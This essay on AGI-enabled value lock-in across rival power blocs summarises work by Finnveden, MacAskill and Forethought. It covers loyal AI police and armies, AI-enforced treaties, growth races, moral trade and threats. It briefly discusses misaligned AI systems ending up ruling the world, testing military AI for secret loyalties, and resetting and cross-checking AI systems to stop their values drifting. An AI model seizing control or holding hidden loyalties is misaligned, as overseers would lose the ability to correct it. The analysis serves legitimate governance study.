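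An AI system's values can drift even if they are stored perfectly, because a working system has to learn. A system that runs a sphere's courts will meet new technologies and arguments, which may change its aims as experience changes people's. Finnveden and colleagues describe several precautions. Rulers could frequently reset each system to a state they had tested. Before an important decision, they could start several copies of the original system, give each copy the information in a different order, and check whether the copies agreed. A system that needed long experience, such as one doing research, could work under supervisors that had spent less time on the subject and so had less chance to drift. Rulers who were still worried could forbid whole lines of inquiry, including moral philosophy.

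The remaining step is enforcement. Regimes often fall because soldiers or police join a revolt or refuse to stop it. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, and also ran the farms and power stations, residents could neither mutiny nor win a strike. At the extreme, a human-level AI system could watch each resident. In 2022, renting hardware that might be powerful enough to run one such system cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the same system might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think rulers could manage with much less surveillance, as long as they controlled dangerous weapons and space travel.

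### What one sphere could do alone

Much of this argument assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. A sphere with rivals lacks that power but could still take many of the steps.

| Step | Could a sphere with rivals take it? |
|---|---|
| Storing values and correcting errors | Yes |
| Resetting and cross-checking AI systems | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Putting down revolts with loyal AI systems | Yes |
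| Making AI systems reliably loyal | Yes, but with less time and under more pressure |
| Halting new technology | Only at home, where it would risk falling behind |
| Preventing foreign attack | Only with strong defences or an agreement |

AI systems are harder to keep loyal in a race between powers. A dominant power could spend decades checking its AI systems with slow, expensive methods, because it could stop everyone else from using faster, less reliable ones. A sphere with a rival would have to match the rival's pace and keep replacing its AI systems with more capable ones, which are harder for the old ones to test. An advantage of having several powers is therefore that rivalry makes lock-in technically harder. But if a hurried power lost control of its AI systems, Finnveden and colleagues think that misaligned AI systems, with goals nobody intended, would probably end up ruling the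 world, rather than ordinary politics resuming.

The number of spheres also affects whether lock-in is global. A few frozen spheres can amount to global value lock-in, but only if every powerful actor is confined to the smaller set of values. Two frozen spheres and an open one would not be global lock-in, because the open one might still adopt new values. If each of three spheres has an independent 50 per cent chance of freezing permanently, the chance that all three freeze is 12.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single world power. Extra spheres therefore greatly help humanity's ability to learn, but, as with the earlier odds of good values, a person born into one at random still has a 50 per cent chance of being in a sphere that freezes.

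### How spheres could freeze

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, describes how a government could lock in a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, and build every military and police system to obey the constitution and accept that AGI's rulings. From time to time, the government would reload the original AGI to check that later versions still agreed with it, which MacAskill compares to letting the US Supreme Court summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

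A single sphere that did this would still have to defend itself against the others, so it matters whether defence is easier than attack, a condition called defence dominance. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round both. MacAskill thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, particularly between star systems. A power that held 40 per cent of the star systems when expansion ended could then keep them indefinitely, unless it chose to trade or give some away. This would require defence to stay easier than attack through every later invention, until nothing important was left to invent.

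Rivals could also freeze by agreement. Governments are reluctant to rely on ordinary treaties because a government that signs one can break it later. With an AGI-enforced treaty, both powers would build its terms into all their police and military systems, and each would inspect the other's. If a president later ordered an invasion, his own army would refuse. Inspectors would need to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, which MacAskill thinks future research could make possible. He expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides because wars and trade disputes waste resources. But a treaty could also bar each power from helping the other's dissidents, which would help freeze both societies.

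No ruler would have to plan for eternity, since the government of a sphere could entrench itself in steps, as in MacAskill's example of ten, twenty and then forty years. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. After ten stages, or 10,230 years, its chance of still being in power is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent,

and this keeps falling towards zero. But if the risk also halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below about 81 per cent. Stepwise entrenchment becomes permanent only if rulers learn to deal with threats faster than new threats appear.

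Even rulers with modest ambitions might take the first steps toward lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could compress decades of technological and political upheaval into a few years. A president who only wanted to finish her term safely might therefore need institutions much more stable than today's. Once a government had built them, keeping them stable for longer might take little extra effort.

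### Whether rivalry would keep spheres open

Foreign pressure has often upset stable societies. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. This is good evidence that rivals can force a government to change its weapons, though the history of the slave trade suggests that they are less reliable at changing its morals.

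Caplan's claim that Soviet party members lost their faith because of foreign prosperity is more relevant to values. For foreign examples to change a state in this way, officials had to know about other societies and think their own was worse, and their loss of faith had to affect what the state did. AGI could interfere with all of this. Rulers could control what officials learned from their AI systems. Even a badly run sphere might be rich enough that its residents had little reason to envy foreigners' living standards. And if AI systems did the officials' work, it wouldn't matter much whether any remaining officials kept their faith.

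Foreign examples might still change the rulers' own minds. But a dictator can ignore them, and MacAskill notes that a dictator would face no pressure to justify his views to anyone. A foreign success might change many more minds in a sphere with a human civil service, or a parliament that could overrule its leader. Caplan's argument therefore applies best to spheres that still share power among people.

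Caplan also thinks that the death and replacement of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China, ahead of comparison with foreign countries. Longer-lived leaders or AI successors could remove this source of change. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that ageing matters less than Caplan thinks, since without it the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. But if dictators mainly lose power through coups and revolts instead, loyal AI police could still make a large difference to how long they rule.

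The conditions that would make several spheres safe from each other are also the ones most likely to let them freeze. A power protected by defence dominance or a reliable treaty can stop adapting, whereas a power with neither has to keep adapting and risks a catastrophic war. Powers might instead compete for trade and prestige without fighting, but nothing guarantees that this would last. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a small yearly chance of entering a state that nobody ever leaves adds up over time. At 0.1 per cent a year, it reaches 63 per cent after a thousand years and almost 100 per cent after ten thousand. The spheres would probably need institutions to keep them open, because rivalry alone could end at any time.

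### How one sphere could outgrow the others

Rivalry could end without a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the main argument starts from the idea that AGI lets a country turn output directly into more workers. More workers produce more output, so growth could keep accelerating, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. The essay illustrates this with the equation

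Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k sets the speed of the acceleration. The table applies it to two spheres that start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and don't trade or copy each other, with k set at 1/6,000.

| Year | Larger sphere | Smaller sphere | Larger sphere's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
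| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the share would stay at 60 per cent. The equation can't be literally true, since it implies infinite output in year 100. Most economists also don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. The argument that one country or bloc could outgrow the rest therefore requires it to have more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already do, and Forethought thinks the United States or China could plausibly pass half alone after leading on AGI.

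Copying is a more serious obstacle. The leader has to invent each technology, while other countries can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in Germany, so much of the new machinery would end up abroad. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. This is a fair point about research, but other countries could still take apart the robots they bought.

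In October 2026, Forethought estimated that the United States had about nine times China's AI computing power. This lead in computing power doesn't show that the United States would use it to shut others out.

The smaller sphere could keep its borders and laws through all this, but with only 2 per cent of the world's output, it would have very little say in how humanity used new resources. If we count value systems as in the survey section, but weight them by output, two uniform spheres with 98 and 2 per cent would count as about 1.1 value systems. MacAskill expects something like this. He thinks that even if no small group seizes power, one country or allied coalition will become far more powerful than all others, because rapid AI progress would turn a small lead into a decisive one. If he is right, the period with several spheres may only be a transition to one, and the case for relying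 on differences between them would hold only during that period.

### What is feasible and what is likely

These analyses mix two kinds of claim. Some concern what a determined power could do, and others concern what will happen.

| Claim | Kind | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers could store detailed values without loss | Feasibility | Finnveden and colleagues call the argument solid |
| An institution could prevent its values from drifting | Feasibility | More likely than not, according to Finnveden and colleagues |
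| A society could stay stable for trillions of years | Feasibility | More likely than not, if no aliens interfere |
| One country or coalition will far outstrip the rest | Forecast | MacAskill expects it |
| Events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in the future's value | Forecast | MacAskill's own estimate |

Sceptics can accept most of the feasibility claims and still doubt that anyone will lock in values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. Other sceptics think the effects of almost anything people do now will fade, since societies have always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. He thinks the main causes of past change, including death, rebellion, conquest and new technology, could all stop operating.

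The sceptics can reasonably reply that a regime has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its average risk of collapse stays below about 0.7 in a million per year, and nobody has watched any institution long enough to justify such a figure. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and rule out every source of drift, and a list of what caused past changes may omit the cause of the next one. A defender of lock-in can say that the risk would fall as rulers gained experience, but that same assumption made the difference between 81 per cent and zero in the example of stepwise entrenchment.

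A much shorter freeze would still be bad for the people living in a sphere. If a regime collapsed after eighty years, sceptics would have been right about the long run, but many of its residents would have spent their whole lives under it.

### Bargains between fixed values

Frozen spheres could still benefit each other through moral trade. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015), a notice of a paper by Toby Ord, describes moral trade as making things better from every participant's point of view. Nobody has to change their mind. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

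Suppose the rulers of sphere A consider the Moon sacred and the rulers of sphere B care about religious freedom. A holds dissenters who want to leave, and B plans to mine the Moon. The numbers measure how much each group of rulers would gain or lose by its own standards.

| Term of the bargain | Rulers of A | Rulers of B |
|---|---|---|
| A lets its dissenters move to B | −2 | +6 |
| B leaves the Moon alone | +5 | −1 |
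| Total | +3 | +5 |

Both groups of rulers gain, and so do the dissenters, but the dissenters' own wishes played no part in the deal. They go free because B's rulers happen to care about them. If B had also banned their religion, nobody would have bargained on their behalf. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse name concentrated power as an obstacle to good outcomes from trade because, with only a few people in charge, the best moral view may have no one to represent it.

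Some bargains would divide up space. One group might want a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and care little about anything beyond it, while another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

Such large gains are unlikely if each side's wishes are unlimited and grow in proportion to resources. Two powers that each want the whole universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other. Sides with unlimited wishes can sometimes share a project, such as a society that is both very free and very happy. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two equal traders with such wishes can at most double the value they each get, because each starts with half of the resources and even a perfect compromise can't be worth more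 to it than having all of them.

The same essay finds much larger gains when many people share a minor goal, as in the earlier model of shared goods. If a million galaxy owners value such a good a thousandth as much as their private projects, and all switch to it, each gives up 1 unit of value and receives 1,000. Three rulers with the same preferences would each receive only 0.003 units, so they would refuse. A deal among three parties would usually not be worth making, even though they could reach one more easily, because each would know that the deal depended on its taking part, whereas a million people would be tempted to let others contribute.

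These results depend on what people want. If everyone spends a fixed share of their wealth on moral causes whatever the price, as people roughly do now, getting more for their money won't lead them to spend more. Forethought also finds that with some preferences, a single ruler funds more shared goods than many people who can't coordinate, because he runs out of private luxuries to buy. Spreading power out helps most when people can also coordinate.

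### How threats could destroy the gains

A power that knows what another cares about also knows how to hurt it. Suppose that after the bargain, A's rulers threaten to imprison another hundred thousand believers unless B gives up some territory. B's rulers would lose 10 by giving in, or 20 by refusing if A carried out the threat. A would lose only 1 by carrying it out. If B's rulers give in, their gain of 5 from the bargain becomes a loss of 5, and they would have been better off never dealing with A. If they refuse and A carries out the threat, a hundred thousand more people are imprisoned, B's rulers end up with a loss of 15, and A's gain falls from 3 to 2.

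B could announce that it never gives in to threats. If A believed this, A would have no reason to threaten B. But AGI could make A's commitments credible too. A could program its prison system to carry out the threat automatically, and the outcome might then depend on which power committed first. The technology that makes treaties trustworthy would therefore also make threats more dangerous. Even paying for the release of prisoners, as West Germany did, could give a cynical government a reason to take more prisoners.

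A few threats could outweigh many bargains. Suppose carrying out a threat does 50 times as much harm as the good those resources would otherwise do. If powers spent 2 per cent of their resources on carrying out threats, the harm would slightly exceed all the good from the other 98 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some moral views come close to this ratio, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. They admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and note that researchers publish little on the subject because writing about it might encourage threats. They also doubt that every power would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

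### Proposed remedies

An AGI-enforced treaty could guarantee the right to leave, because a government's own border guards would disobey an order to close the border. Under an ordinary treaty, only the other power could punish a government that closed its border. The AGI-enforced treaty would also need to name a place that had to admit each emigrant, and require AI tutors to tell children that other societies exist. Even illiberal rulers might sign if another power offered something they wanted more, as in the Moon bargain.

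This would be a great improvement on uniform spheres with closed borders. But it depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet, and on the consent of rulers who may prefer a captive population. It also wouldn't help people whom a regime had designed to approve of its rule. And if the drafters made a mistake, such as defining "resident" to exclude digital minds, the AI systems would enforce the mistake as faithfully as the rest.

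Agreements that expire would give people a chance to correct such mistakes. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first worldwide communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect after another four. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. With AGI, 20 years could bring far more political change than they do now, so MacAskill suggests that an agreement might instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing.

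Expiry helps only if someone is still free to refuse renewal. A regime that spent its first 20 years eliminating opponents would renew itself. A ruler's emergency powers should lapse by default, but the right to emigrate should not, because rulers could abolish it by failing to renew it.

Delaying the division of space would keep a temporary lead from becoming permanent. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the first power to capture much of it could outgrow the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill suggests new laws forbidding claims beyond the solar system without international agreement, or restrictions that begin once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the Earth's. He thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, and that whoever arrives first will probably keep what they take. A delay would help preserve a balance between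 spheres, but it would not change the situation of the people inside them.

Of these remedies, only sharing power inside each sphere deals with uniformity directly. Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, let their different branches oversee it, test it for secret loyalties, and require it to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. MacAskill also suggests that a coalition of democracies could develop AGI together, with power balanced between them, although he warns that any single leading project increases the risk of autocracy. He says all his proposals need more research and expects many to prove misguided.

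Leaders may have some reason to accept limits while the outcome of the AI race is uncertain. MacAskill argues that if AGI makes the world extremely rich, a guaranteed 80 per cent of its wealth is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. This applies to rival politicians within a country as well as to rival countries. But a leader who already commands a loyal AI army no longer faces that uncertainty, so the argument is strongest before governments hand policing and defence over to AI.
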